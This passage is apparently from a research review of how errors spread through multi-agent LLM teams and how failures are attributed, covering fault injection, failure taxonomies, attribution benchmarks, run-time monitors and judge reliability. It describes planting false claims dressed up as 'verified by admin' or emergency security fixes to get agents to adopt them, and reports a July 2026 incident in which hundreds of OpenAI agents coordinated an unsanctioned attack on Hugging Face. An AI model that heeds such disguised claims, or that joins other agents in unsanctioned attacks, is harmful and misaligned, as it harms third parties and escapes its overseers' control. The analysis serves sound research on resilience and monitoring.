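According to the appendix, a single agent could take at most ten steps per task. A mesh of three agents could take 27, with three steps per agent in each of three rounds. A star's workers could take 45, plus the hub's own steps. The star solved almost the same share of tasks as the single agent but less than a third as many per token, so it must have used about three times as many tokens.

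If the teams did have a larger budget, their gain in financial analysis may come partly from the extra steps. These questions typically take an expert 15 to 30 minutes, and an agent limited to ten steps may have run out before finishing. A single agent with 45 steps would be a fairer comparison for the star. The losses in crafting would be more striking, because the teams did worse despite doing more work. They would also be harder to explain, because Kim and colleagues attribute them largely to a fixed budget that left too few tokens for communication.

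### What changed in the revision

The first version covered 180 configurations and included a formula that predicts a configuration's success from the model, the tasks and the way the team coordinates. The formula explained 51% of the variation in success among configurations left out of the fitting (a cross-validated R² of 0.513). With six sets of tasks and 260 configurations, that share fell to 37% (an R² of 0.373).

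The revision also tests the formula's ingredients more strictly. The number of tools, for instance, is the same for every configuration on a given set of tasks, so 260 configurations provide at most six different values. Treating them as 260 separate pieces of evidence makes a pattern look more certain than it is. Once Kim and colleagues allowed for this, the *p*-value for the number of tools rose from below 0.001 to 0.172. (A *p*-value is the probability of a pattern at least this strong if there were no real effect, and researchers commonly require less than 0.05.)

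The same correction weakened the first version's prominent advice that extra agents stop helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. The *p*-value for this effect rose from 0.004 to 0.105. Kim and colleagues separately corrected for testing 19 hypotheses. Only the single agent's success rate, which mostly reflects how hard the tasks are, remains statistically significant after both corrections.

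Trace-level amplification alone doesn't predict success (*p* = 0.658). In combination with the single agent's success rate, it does (*p* = 0.022), but the result is not significant after correction for 19 tests. The formula in the first version seems to have used one amplification value per topology. If so, it could not separate the effect of amplification from other differences between topologies, such as a star and a mesh.

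The two added benchmarks consist of repairs to real software (SWE-bench Verified) and command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench). Because these are expensive to run, Kim and colleagues used only 20 tasks from each, so each task is worth five percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 completed 13 repairs alone (65%, confidence interval 45% to 85%) and 14 in a mesh (70%, confidence interval 50% to 90%).

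Averaging the nine models gives a somewhat steadier picture:

| Topology | Software repairs solved | Command-line tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 52.2% | 34.4% |
| Independent workers | 44.4% | 35.0% |
| Star | 50.6% | 27.8% |
| Mesh | 49.4% | 32.2% |
| Hybrid | 51.1% | 29.4% |

Independent workers did worst on software repairs, as the earlier results would suggest. On command-line tasks they did best and the star did worst, the reverse of their ranking by trace-level amplification. All nine models attempted the same 20 tasks, which for the command line were the first 20 in the benchmark, so the reversal might disappear with other tasks. It is still reason enough not to assume that a hub generally protects against errors.

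Kim and colleagues also tested the formula on the web research tasks with three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash. It predicted that the hybrid would be best with all three and solve 56% of the tasks. The hybrid solved 39% to 44%, and a star or a mesh did better with each model. Independent workers did worse than a single agent with GPT-5.2 (35% against 45%) but slightly better with both Gemini models (40% against 36%, and 36% against 34%). Whether independent workers do worse than a single agent therefore depends on the model as well as the tasks.

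### Weak agents instead of faulty ones

One part of the study comes close to fault injection without planting anything. On the web research tasks, Kim and colleagues replaced some of a team's agents with weaker models, which make more mistakes of their own. The scores for all-strong teams below follow from the differences they report:

| Team | GPT-5 with GPT-5 nano | Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro with 2.0 Flash |
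|---|---|---|---|
| Star, all strong | 34% | 43% | 37% |
| Star, weak workers | 19% | 37% | 18% |
| Star, weak hub | 21% | 42% | 23% |
| Mesh, all strong | 50% | 43% | 43% |
| Mesh, one weak agent of three | 56% | 45% | 47% |
| Mesh, two weak agents of three | 51% | 48% | 37% |

With the OpenAI and Google models, one weak hub lowered the star's score almost as much as three weak workers did, which fits the evidence from planted faults that an agent in charge can do more damage than one that carries out the work. With the Claude models, a weak hub made almost no difference. The meshes scored slightly higher when one of their three agents was weak, though a difference of two to six tasks in 100 could be chance.

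These scores measure the net effect of natural errors, but not which errors spread. The weak agent in a mesh may have corrected its mistakes by adopting the others' better answers during discussion, or it may have kept its own answers and lost the final vote. In the second case, a mesh with two weak agents could fail. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to follow claims through the team, as Xie and colleagues do with planted claims.

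A low score doesn't show whether an error spread, either. When a star with weak workers fails, a worker may have passed on a false statement, or it may have found nothing useful for the hub to pass on. In the second case, no error has spread between agents, and a better check on messages wouldn't help.

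## Finding the cause in records of failed runs

Developers can often tell why a team of agents failed by reading the log of the failed run, which records every message and tool call in order. Unlike REPA, this method doesn't need a healthy run of the same task for comparison. Researchers use such logs to learn which kinds of failure are common and which step caused a particular failure.

### Fourteen kinds of failure

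Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, built a widely used classification called MAST, short for Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. They collected logs from seven frameworks, including MetaGPT, ChatDev and Magentic-One. Experts read 150 of the logs without a fixed list of categories, noted what went wrong, and grouped their notes into 14 failure modes. A judge model then applied the list to a larger collection of 1,642 logs. This table gives each mode's share of all the failures found:

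| Category | Failure modes | Total |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Repeating steps (15.7%); not knowing when to stop (12.4%); disobeying the task (11.8%); losing the conversation history (2.8%); disobeying the assigned role (1.5%) | 44.2% |
| Coordination | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%); drifting from the task (7.4%); not asking for clarification (6.8%); restarting the conversation (2.2%); ignoring another agent's input (1.9%); withholding information (0.85%) | 32.3% |
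| Checking | Checking incorrectly (9.1%); checking incompletely or not at all (8.2%); stopping too early (6.2%) | 23.5% |

Coordination and checking failures together make up 55.8% of all failures. But the most common coordination failure, in which an agent acts against its own reasoning, can also occur in a single-agent system. The two types that most directly concern the exchange of information, ignoring another agent's input and withholding information, account for less than 3% of all failures.

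That small share doesn't show that errors rarely spread, because MAST has no failure mode for accepting a teammate's false claim. A run in which this happened would probably count as a failure of checking or as whichever mode describes the original mistake.

Three annotators labelled the same logs separately, and their agreement was 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They had already compared labels and revised the definitions over several rounds, so new annotators might agree less. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators sorted failures into four patterns taken from MAST, and their agreement on the main pattern was only 0.62.

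The judge model's agreement with the human labels was 0.77, which is high enough to estimate rough shares, but the shares for rarer failure modes may be inaccurate. A different judge might also produce different shares. In *MAESTRO* (2026), several judge models given the same outputs and definitions of failure disagreed about the causes.

MAST's list of failure modes also reflects the teams that Cemri and colleagues studied. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), the agents in those teams shared an orchestrator and a workspace. Some of the modes, such as restarting the conversation, don't arise in teams where each agent keeps a private record. Those teams have other problems that MAST doesn't list, such as an agent never discovering that another agent has a needed skill.

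MAST counts how often a failure mode appears, which may differ from how often it makes a run fail. For example, agents may repeat a step because an earlier wrong result left them with no way forward. The repetition is then a symptom, and limiting it alone would shorten the run without preventing the failure.

### The decisive error

To separate causes from symptoms, researchers look for the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. In this made-up log, a team has to find the cheapest of three suppliers for 500 units:

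| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orchestrator | Asks for each supplier's price for 500 units |
| 2 | Researcher | Reports $4.10 for A, $3.90 for B and $4.30 for C |
| 3 | Analyst | Calculates totals of $2,050, $1,950 and $2,150 |
| 4 | Checker | Confirms the arithmetic |
| 5 | Orchestrator | Recommends B |

Supplier B charges $3.90 only for orders above 1,000 units. For 500 units its price is $4.40, so the team should have recommended A. The failure becomes visible at step 5, but the orchestrator chose correctly from the totals it had, and the analyst calculated those totals correctly from the reported prices. With the right price at step 2, the same later steps would have led to A.

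Correcting step 4 would also have saved the run, if the checker had checked the prices as well as the arithmetic. Both mistakes therefore pass the test, and the definition selects step 2 because it came earlier. A developer might still prefer to improve the checker, which could catch other mistakes by the researcher too.

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) formally define a decisive error. Let *Z*(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. In a run with *Z* = 1, the pair (*i*, *t*) is a decisive error if replacing agent *i*'s action at step *t* with a correct one, keeping everything before it and adjusting what follows, gives a run with *Z* = 0. If several pairs qualify, they choose the one with the smallest *t*.

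Which mistake counts as the decisive error depends heavily on what "adjust what follows" means. Zhang and colleagues adjust the later actions "to ensure correctness". If every later step is also correct, fixing the first real mistake will almost always save the run, so the decisive error is essentially the first mistake that mattered. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) instead let the run continue after the correction, so a later agent could still make it fail. In *DCFA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) allow for runs that no single correction can save, and in those cases choose the correction that would reduce the failure most.

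One log that *DCFA* examines shows why the choice of definition matters. Three agents had to find the missing character in a short program. At step 8, the web agent returned incomplete definitions of the programming language's operators, and at step 9 the orchestrator passed them on. At step 12, the assistant made up a solution from these definitions. The team answered "k", but the missing character was a backtick.

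*DCFA* identifies step 12 as the decisive error because a language model predicted, without rerunning the team, that correcting step 8 or 9 would have reduced the failure but not fully removed it. With complete definitions from step 8, though, the assistant might have had no reason to make anything up. To settle the question, researchers would have to rerun the team several times from the same step, with and without the correction, because the team might also succeed by chance.

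Some failures may have no decisive error. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studied single agents that served simulated customers of an airline and a shop. Success depended on the final contents of a database, so a program could check after every step whether the correct result was still possible. The agent took a step that made it impossible in only 66 of 596 failed runs (11%). In the others, the agent stopped or handed the customer to a human while it could still have completed the task.

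### The first benchmark of attribution

Zhang and colleagues built Who&When, a benchmark for finding the decisive error in a failed run. A method receives the run's log and has to name the responsible agent and the decisive step. The benchmark contains 184 logs of attempts to answer difficult questions, many of which require web searches. Of these logs, 126 come from teams that a program assembled anew for each question, and they have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a team designed by hand, and have up to 130 steps.

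Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the logs, or about 27 minutes per log. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels and discussed these until they agreed. *Artifact-to-Capability* (2026) points out that they worked by reading the logs, although a decisive error is defined by what would happen if it were corrected. The labels are therefore careful expert opinions about causes.

Zhang and colleagues tested three simple methods with GPT-4o as the judge:

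- All at once: the judge reads the whole log and names the agent and the step.
- Step by step: the judge reads one more step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- Binary search: the judge decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this with the chosen half until one step remains.

This table shows how often each method was right when the judge did not know the correct answer to the original question:

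| Method | Agent, generated teams | Step, generated teams | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| All at once | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Binary search | 30.1% | 16.6% | 36.2% | 6.9% |

On the generated teams' logs, all three methods found the decisive step less often than random choice would. The paper's abstract reports that the best method had 53.5% accuracy for agents and 14.2% for steps, but these averages come from different methods. The 53.5% is for reading the log all at once, which found only 8.7% of the steps. The 14.2% is for reading it step by step, which found only 32.1% of the agents.

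Reading step by step probably identifies fewer of the responsible agents because the judge stops at the first apparent mistake, even if the team later corrects it. Reading the whole log at once shows the judge the outcome, but the judge must then pick one step from a long text. In the longest logs, with 93 steps or more, all three methods found almost none of the decisive steps.

Naming the right agent is also much easier than finding its mistake. A team has only a few agents, and in the Magentic-One logs the web agent made more of the decisive errors than any other, so a judge could score fairly well by always blaming it. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8% of the Magentic-One logs but the right step in only 6.9%. Agent-level accuracy may still help a developer decide which agent to improve, since Zhang and colleagues found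 that all three methods correctly identified the agent with the most decisive errors over the whole set.

### Newer methods

Later methods try to reconstruct how each step contributed to the result. DCFA has a language model draw a graph of which steps influenced which others and choose one step as the suspected cause. It then moves along the graph and estimates how much correcting each neighbouring step would improve the final answer.

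Liao and colleagues' method, EMFA, starts at the step where the failure becomes visible and traces the information used there back to its source. It also looks for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing. A language model then compares up to four candidate causes and judges which one, if corrected, would have prevented the failure.

*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) mainly changes what the judge reads. Its program starts with the agent that gave the final answer and selects earlier steps that assigned work to that agent or contain the same distinctive numbers and phrases. It replaces repeated passages with references, adds a short overview of the whole run, and asks the judge for a decision in a single call.

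The following table compares how often the methods found the exact decisive step in Who&When:

| Method | Judge model | Correct answer supplied | Generated teams | Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | GPT-4o | No | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| Step by step | GPT-4o | Yes | 25.5% | 7.0% |
| DCFA | GPT-5 | Yes | 47.6% | 24.1% |
| DCFA, rerun by Luo and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Yes | 40.5% | 31.0% |
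| DCFA, rerun by Luo and colleagues | GLM-5.3-Flash | Yes | 43.7% | 20.7% |
| EMFA | GPT-4o | No | 50.0% | 32.8% |
| EMFA | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | No | 40.5% | 24.6% |
| CoLFA | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Yes | 52.4% | 27.6% |
| CoLFA | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Yes | 52.4% | 32.8% |

The newer methods clearly beat the first ones, but the table doesn't show which newer method is best. EMFA worked without the correct answer, which is a harder task, and none of its rows uses exactly the same judge as a row for DCFA or CoLFA. Knowing the answer helped the step-by-step method a lot on the generated teams' logs but made little difference on the Magentic-One logs, where the score fell by about one log.

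Liao and colleagues also took many of the scores for competing methods from the original papers. For CHIEF, an earlier method that builds a graph of causes, they list 45.6% on the generated teams' logs and 29.3% on Magentic-One's. When Luo and colleagues reran CHIEF with two newer judge models, it scored 36.5% and 41.3% on the generated teams' logs, but only 13.8% and 10.3% on Magentic-One's, even though they supplied the correct answer. Changing the judge or implementation can therefore change a score by more than the gap between leading methods.

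Those gaps amount to only a few logs. EMFA's lead of 3.45 percentage points over CHIEF on the Magentic-One logs is a difference of two logs out of 58. In each of the three comparisons by Luo and colleagues, CoLFA led its strongest rival by between four and six logs out of 184. DCFA also found more of the Magentic-One errors than CoLFA did when both used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

EMFA did best with GPT-4o, even though that was the oldest of the four models Liao and colleagues tried. On the generated teams, EMFA found 50.0% of the decisive steps with GPT-4o and about 40% with each of the others. The method includes rules for dividing responsibility between agents, such as the one that writes a plan and the one that carries it out. The researchers may have fitted these rules and their prompts to GPT-4o's behaviour.

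Changing the prompt can greatly affect how often the same judge finds the decisive step in the same logs. When Luo and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the plain all-at-once prompt, it found the decisive step in 2 of the 58 Magentic-One logs. It found the step in 17 with A2P, a prompt that guides the judge to reason about causes and corrections. The judge could evidently find many of these steps in a long log, so it probably did worse with the plain prompt partly because it didn't know what the annotators would count as decisive.

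Human agreement gives some idea of how high these scores could go. In *Repair or Resample?*, all three annotators chose the same point of failure in 74% of cases, and at least two did in 96%. That study used different logs and defined the point of failure slightly differently, but its results suggest that a perfect score on Who&When would partly mean matching the choices of three particular experts.

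Longer logs remain much harder. Luo and colleagues also tested CoLFA on LongRCA, a benchmark of 1,140 failed runs that average 156 steps, without giving it the correct answers. CoLFA found the exact step in 22% to 24% of the runs, compared with about 1% for the all-at-once prompt. It came within five steps in 33% to 36%, and its choice was on average about 35 steps from the labelled one. Its lead over the best rival was small but statistically reliable. It used about a tenth as many tokens as RAFFLES, which was the strongest earlier method with one of the two judges.

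### Guessing from the position

A method can also find the labelled step without analysing the run. Naagarajan and Streif had no decisive step to label in most of their failed runs, so they labelled the point where the agent gave up, which usually comes at the end. A rule that always picks the last step was therefore right 67% to 96% of the time. On the few failures whose decisive step they could confirm by replaying the run, the same rule did little better than chance.

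They recommend subtracting the score of the best simple rule, such as always naming the first, middle or last step, from every method's score. If a method finds 80% of the labelled steps in a benchmark where always naming the last step finds 75%, reading the log has gained it five percentage points. A method that finds 30% where the best rule finds 5% has gained 25 points, although its raw score is much lower.

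With this correction, the methods they tested gained nothing on failures where the agent gave up, but several published methods kept a clear advantage on other sets of logs. The high figures for the last-step rule come from their own single-agent runs and don't show how well the rule would do on Who&When.

### Planting the cause

Researchers can avoid some arguments about which error was decisive by creating it themselves. In *Who&When Pro*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) plant one error in a successful run. According to *ReCast* (2026), they keep the changed run only if it fails. This produced 12,326 failed runs from 15 frameworks, and the agent, step and type of error are known for each run. These labels have a better causal basis than expert opinion because the same run succeeded before the change. But unless the researchers repeat the changed run, they can't tell whether it failed by chance.

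However, the planted errors may differ from natural ones, as in any fault injection. Attribution also seems easier when only one agent is involved. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the single-agent runs because scores on them are already close to the maximum, and uses 1,750 text-only runs by teams of agents. The published files also contain information about how the researchers built each run, which gives away where the planted error is, so *BLADE* (2026) removes it before testing.

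TRAIL, by Deshpande and colleagues (2025), tests whether a method can find every error in a run, not just the decisive one. In the supplier example, that would include both the wrong price at step 2 and the inadequate check at step 4. AgentErrorBench, by Zhu and colleagues (2025), tests whether a method can find the mistakes that trigger later ones, which would put the emphasis on step 2, since the wrong price made the later totals wrong. A method that reported both steps would do well on TRAIL but would not have made the choice between them that Who&When requires. These benchmarks therefore measure different skills, and a developer who wants to improve every agent may learn more from a complete list of errors than from a single decisive one.

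### Detecting a failure in time

All these methods start with a run already known to have failed. A monitor meant to prevent failures has a harder task. It has only the steps so far to work with, usually has no correct answer to compare against, and must first determine whether anything is wrong. *CatchBench* (2026) therefore distinguishes between checking a system's design before it runs, checking during a run, and checking the complete log afterwards. A method that does well with the complete log may do badly during the run because the evidence it relies on doesn't exist yet.

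In the supplier example, nothing in the messages looks wrong at step 2, so a monitor would have to open the supplier's price list to find the condition for large orders. After the run, someone who knows that A was the right answer has a good reason to check B's price. An attribution method also can't serve as an alarm without changes, because it picks a step as the cause of failure in every log, and would do so even if the run had succeeded.

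MAS-FIRE's occurrence rate, which measures how often a team reacts to a planted fault, avoids part of this problem because the researchers know that every run contains a fault. In ordinary use, nobody knows in advance which runs contain faults, so a monitor's false alarms matter more. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs fail, and a monitor flags 60% of the failures and 10% of the successes. It will flag 30 failed runs and 95 successful ones, so about three alarms in four will be false.

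Naagarajan and Streif measured how well several signals separate failed runs from successful ones. Their main score is the probability that a signal ranks a random failed run as more suspicious than a random successful one, so guessing would score 0.5. The number of steps alone scored 0.72. A measure of how much the language model's internal activity differed from its activity in successful runs scored 0.79. A language model that read the logs scored 0.43, no better than guessing, and labeled 99% of the runs as failures.

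About 90% of the runs in this test failed, so the judge's verdicts were often right, but they were useless for deciding which runs to check. The measure of internal activity is promising because it needs no examples of failure, but its score dropped to 0.62 on failures with no tool errors. The researchers recommend using such a monitor to choose which runs a person should review first, not to replace the review.

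The test also covered only single agents and scored complete runs, not warnings during a run. In a team, a warning may arrive after other agents have used the error. To measure whether detection comes in time, a benchmark would have to record how many steps remain between the warning and the first irreversible action.

### Teams in actual use

There is much less evidence on how teams fail in daily use, because companies rarely publish their logs. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025) reports a survey of 306 practitioners and 20 detailed case studies. In the study, 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 74% of the developers relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. The study covers agents in general, so it can't show how often errors spread through teams. But frequent human intervention limits how far any error can spread,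 and logs of such short runs are closer in length to those of the generated teams in Who&When than to the long ones in LongRCA.

Developers' accounts of their own systems are more detailed, but developers choose what to report. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a star in which a lead agent assigns research tasks to several others. Early versions started as many as 50 agents for simple questions. When the lead agent gave short, vague instructions, the others misunderstood their tasks or repeated one another's searches. Users complained that the agents missed obvious information, and the developers could not tell why until they recorded each run in full. Much of this trouble came from the lead agent's instructions, as the tests with planted faults would suggest. Anthropic doesn't report how often each problem occurred.

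An incident in July 2026 produced a far larger record, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation of it in August. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working separately on a security test exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an unsanctioned attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A course of action spread among these agents, so a benchmark that tracked only false claims could have missed it.

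A record like this can show which agents joined, when they joined, and what they had read beforehand. It is much harder to tell how many joined because of the messages. Agents with similar tasks may arrive at the same plan independently, and those that already favour a plan may be more likely to seek out messages about it. If most agents joined soon after first reading about the attack, that would suggest it spread between them, but a comparison with agents that worked entirely alone would be stronger evidence.

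The idea of a decisive error is also of limited use when so many agents are involved. Correcting the agent that first proposed the attack might have prevented it, or another agent might have proposed it an hour later. In that case, the most useful cause for developers to fix would be the channel that let supposedly separate agents communicate, although it would not appear as a mistake in any agent's log.

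## Whether the scores measure resilience

Studies of agent teams sometimes reach opposite conclusions about similar designs. They disagree most clearly about whether a hub limits the spread of errors or adds to it, and about how much damage a single planted error does.

### Whether a hub contains errors

When Huang and colleagues made one agent faulty, hierarchical systems lost the least accuracy. Kim and colleagues report that star-shaped teams, in which a central agent connects to all the others, amplified errors less than teams of independent workers did. But when Xie and colleagues planted a false claim in the central agent of a star-shaped team, every agent adopted it.

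The amplification figures don't help settle the question because they estimate extra work, not wrong results. The other two results are compatible if a hub's effect depends on where the error starts, since Huang and colleagues mainly planted faults in workers. The best evidence for this explanation comes from Xie and colleagues, who also planted a claim in a worker in the same two frameworks and found infection rates of only 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph.

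These two figures may overstate how well a hub protects a team. Each star had four agents, so one worker adopting the claim would make the rate 25%. Unless the researchers excluded that worker from the count, it often did not adopt the claim or never acted, so the hub had nothing to stop in those runs.

Huang and colleagues also compared two teams of four GPT-3.5 agents on 50 maths questions. The number of correct answers is in brackets:

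| Topology | No fault | AutoTransform | AutoInject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 36% (18) | 30% (15) | 28% (14) |
| Fully connected | 28% (14) | 20% (10) | 16% (8) |

The researchers conclude that a single leader limits the spread of errors. But the star team lost only one or two fewer correct answers than the fully connected team, a difference that could be due to chance. Their results with another language model, LLaMA-3.1-70B, are stronger evidence. Hierarchical systems lost 9 points with AutoTransform and 21 with AutoInject, while the linear and flat systems lost between 35 and 62.

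The frequent failures of Zhou and colleagues' hierarchical team show that a hub does not stop every error that starts in a worker. To stop such errors, the hub seems to need both a correct starting point of its own and something to check the workers' output against.

How much a hub helps overall also depends on how often errors start there. CrewAI's infection rate is 100% when an error starts in the hub and 15.9% when it starts in another agent. If errors started equally often in each of four agents, the average would be 37%. If half of them started in the hub, it would be 58%.

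A hub can also cause most of the infections without making most of the errors. At the same rates, a hub that started 47% of the errors would account for about 85% of the infections. A similar effect may explain why about the same share of the errors in AI-Q's reports traced back to its orchestrator.

A benchmark that plants faults only in workers will favour teams with hubs, and one that plants them only in hubs will favour teams without them. To compare the two designs fairly, a benchmark would have to plant faults in each position separately and weight the results by how often natural errors start there.

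### Near-total adoption or a small loss

Xie and colleagues found that an outdated notice reached every agent in five of six frameworks. When Yu and colleagues altered a text that one agent read, average accuracy fell by only 2 to 4 percentage points.

Part of the gap comes from where the researchers put the error. The outdated notice was in an agent's own instructions, while the altered text was only in its reading material. The loss was much larger when the whole team read the altered text.

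How credible a claim seems matters at least as much. Xie and colleagues also inserted false claims into ordinary messages. Plainly stated claims almost never reached the final result, except in one setting, where they reached it in 46.7% of runs. When the researchers added phrases such as "verified by admin" or presented the claim as an emergency security fix, the claims reached 77% to 100% of final results in every framework except CrewAI, where they reached 32% to 52%. Huang and colleagues describe a similar effect in code, where agents accepted a faulty line after it was marked as corrected in a comment beside it.

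Agents also need a way to check the claim. The outdated notice concerned a move to a new data source, which an agent might not be able to verify from the task alone. A teammate with the original text, however, can notice an altered date because it contradicts that text.

Adoption and accuracy measure different things, so a team can lose only a few points of accuracy even if its final agent adopts the altered fact quite often. Suppose a team answers 35% of questions correctly, its final agent adopts the altered fact in 20% of runs, and the fact changes the answer in half of those. Accuracy falls by 0.35 × 0.20 × 0.50, or 3.5 points. If the final agent adopted the fact in every run, accuracy would fall by 17.5 points. These numbers are made up, but they give losses like those that Yu and colleagues measured.

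The two measures can also move in opposite directions. Xie and colleagues do not count a claim as adopted if an agent explicitly rejects it, whereas the judge in Yu and colleagues' study marks a team wrong if it declines to answer. A team that noticed two conflicting dates and declined to choose would have an adoption rate of zero and still lose accuracy.

The evidence that placement and credibility affect the scores is fairly strong, because each study varied one of them while keeping the rest of its method the same. It is less certain how much the choice of measure adds to the effect. Researchers would have to report both adoption and correct answers for the same runs to find out.

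### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

Earlier research on conventional software found the same problem. In *On Fault Representativeness of Software Fault Injection*, Natella, Cotroneo and colleagues (2013) ran more than 3.8 million experiments with planted coding mistakes in three real systems. Up to 72% of the planted faults were consistently caught by the systems' routine tests. Such faults would rarely survive into released software, so a benchmark full of them would mostly measure how a system copes with problems its users rarely encounter. The researchers proposed removing these faults before testing.

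Benchmarks for agents could do the same by leaving out errors that ordinary checks always catch. Xie and colleagues found that when agents reviewed their own messages, plainly stated claims stayed out of 73% to 100% of results, but claims made to look credible stayed out of only 1% to 19%. A benchmark with only plain claims would make self-review look like a good defence, although those claims seldom reached the result even without self-review.

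The mix of faults matters too. Huang and colleagues sorted 80 coding errors that AutoInject had written:

| Type of error | Number |
|---|---|
| Wrong index or range | 23 |
| Wrong calculation | 20 |
| Wrong logic | 12 |
| Wrong output or format | 9 |
| Infinite loop | 6 |
| Wrong function call or other runtime problem | 6 |
| Wrong starting value | 4 |

They argue that this variety keeps any one type of error from dominating the results. But a varied set of errors can still differ from the mistakes agents actually make. To check this, researchers would have to classify the agents' own errors on the same problems by the same types. Some of the failures that Cemri and colleagues found, such as repeated steps, can also arise without a wrong line of code, and AutoInject would miss those cases.

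It is unclear whether planted errors are generally easier or harder to correct than natural ones. If the agents that write and check the work run on the same model, they may share the misunderstanding behind a natural error, while a line that another program changed may look out of place. However, Jamshidi found that discussion slightly reduced ordinary errors but increased planted ones.

A more direct test would take natural errors from failed runs, plant them in new runs, and compare the results with those for artificial errors. If the teams ranked in the same order with both kinds of error, artificial errors would be sufficient for ranking them. Using artificial errors to predict how often a team will fail would also require both kinds to be about equally hard to correct.

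### How far to trust the judges

Many of these scores depend on a program that decides whether a claim is true, whether an agent has adopted it, or what went wrong in a run. Researchers check such judges in different ways:

| Study | What the judge decides | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues | Type of failure | Human labels | Agreement of 0.77 |
| Yu and colleagues | Change in factual errors | Two other language models | Agreement of 0.87 |
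| Yu and colleagues | Change in hallucinations | Two other language models | Agreement of 0.60 |
| Xie and colleagues | Whether known facts support a claim | Human labels | 71% correct |

The results use different scales, so they don't show which judge is best, and they don't show which mistakes each judge makes. The judge in the last row is a small language model that screens claims for the defensive layer. GPT-4o-mini was right more often (79% of cases), but it approved 20.5% of the claims that the facts did not support, compared with 2.3% for the small model. The small model was therefore the better choice for a filter meant to stop false claims. The percentages are consistent with a test set of only 52 claims, so even this comparison is rough.

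Simple rules can also fail. Kim and colleagues count two statements as contradictory if their text similarity score is below 0.3. This rule could miss the contradiction between "Revenue rose by 5%" and "Revenue fell by 5%" because the texts are very similar, and it could count "Revenue rose by 5%" and "The factory is in Ohio" as contradictory even though they don't conflict. It may therefore measure how many topics the agents cover more than how often they disagree.

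A judge's mistakes usually make teams look more alike. Suppose a judge flags 90% of the agents that have adopted a false claim and 10% of those that haven't. If 10% of Team C's agents and 20% of Team D's agents adopt the claim, the judge will report 18% and 26%. Team D's reported rate is then only about 1.4 times Team C's, although its true rate is twice as high.

The order can even reverse if the judge makes more mistakes about one team than the other. Suppose Team C's agents often warn one another about false claims, and the judge mistakes these warnings for adoption and wrongly flags 20% of the agents. Team C's reported rate is then 27%, slightly worse than Team D's. The re-scored trip-planning team shows that judges make this mistake.

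Researchers can correct for a judge's mistakes if people label a sample of outputs from every team, since the judge's error rates may differ between teams. Searching for a planted codeword avoids the need for a judge, but it misses agents that express the same idea in other words.

### Resilience or general ability

A more capable model may resist errors simply because it can solve the task itself. If so, a resilience benchmark would mostly measure the same thing as ordinary benchmarks. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested for this problem by combining many models' results on general benchmarks into one capability score, then calculating how strongly each safety benchmark correlated with it. Many correlated strongly, so progress on them could reflect greater general capability rather than better safety.

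The same test would work for resilience, but it needs many models, because two unrelated rankings of three models would agree perfectly by chance one time in six. Yu and colleagues used three models, and Huang and colleagues used mainly two.

Existing results show that a more capable model can be less resilient. In Jia and colleagues' blind-trust test, for example, GPT-5 did much worse than the weaker DeepSeek-V3.

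The scores that Huang and colleagues report also depend on how researchers account for capability. This table gives the average scores over the three structures, with the share of the clean score that remained:

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 54.3 | 67.5 |
| AutoTransform | 42.9 (79%) | 49.3 (73%) |
| AutoInject | 42.2 (78%) | 56.2 (83%) |

GPT-4o has the higher score in every row, so a leaderboard of scores under faults would rank it first. But it keeps a smaller share of its fault-free score than the other model does with AutoTransform, and a larger share with AutoInject.

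The two methods probably disagree because a model's capability also affects the errors it introduces. With AutoTransform, the faulty agent runs on the same model as its teammates, so GPT-4o is better at hiding errors as well as finding them. In the linear systems, GPT-4o's average score fell from 67.2 to 30.1, below GPT-3.5's score of 38.2 with a faulty agent. With AutoInject, GPT-3.5 wrote the errors for both, so the GPT-4o teams had to find a weaker model's mistakes. Dividing by the clean score doesn't remove either effect.

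Whether this is a problem depends on who uses the score. A company buying a finished system may not care whether its resilience comes from the model or from how the agent team is designed. A developer choosing between team designs needs to separate the two, and so should compare the designs using the same model and the same planted errors.

### Small teams and older models

Most of the evidence comes from small teams, such as Huang and colleagues' systems of two to five agents. The growth condition in Xie and colleagues' model shows why larger teams might behave differently. In a mesh of *n* agents, ρ is *n* − 1, and in a two-way star it is √(*n* − 1). Suppose β is 0.02 and δ is 0.3, so that a claim grows only if βρ exceeds 0.3:

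| Agents | βρ in a star | βρ in a mesh |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 1.98 |

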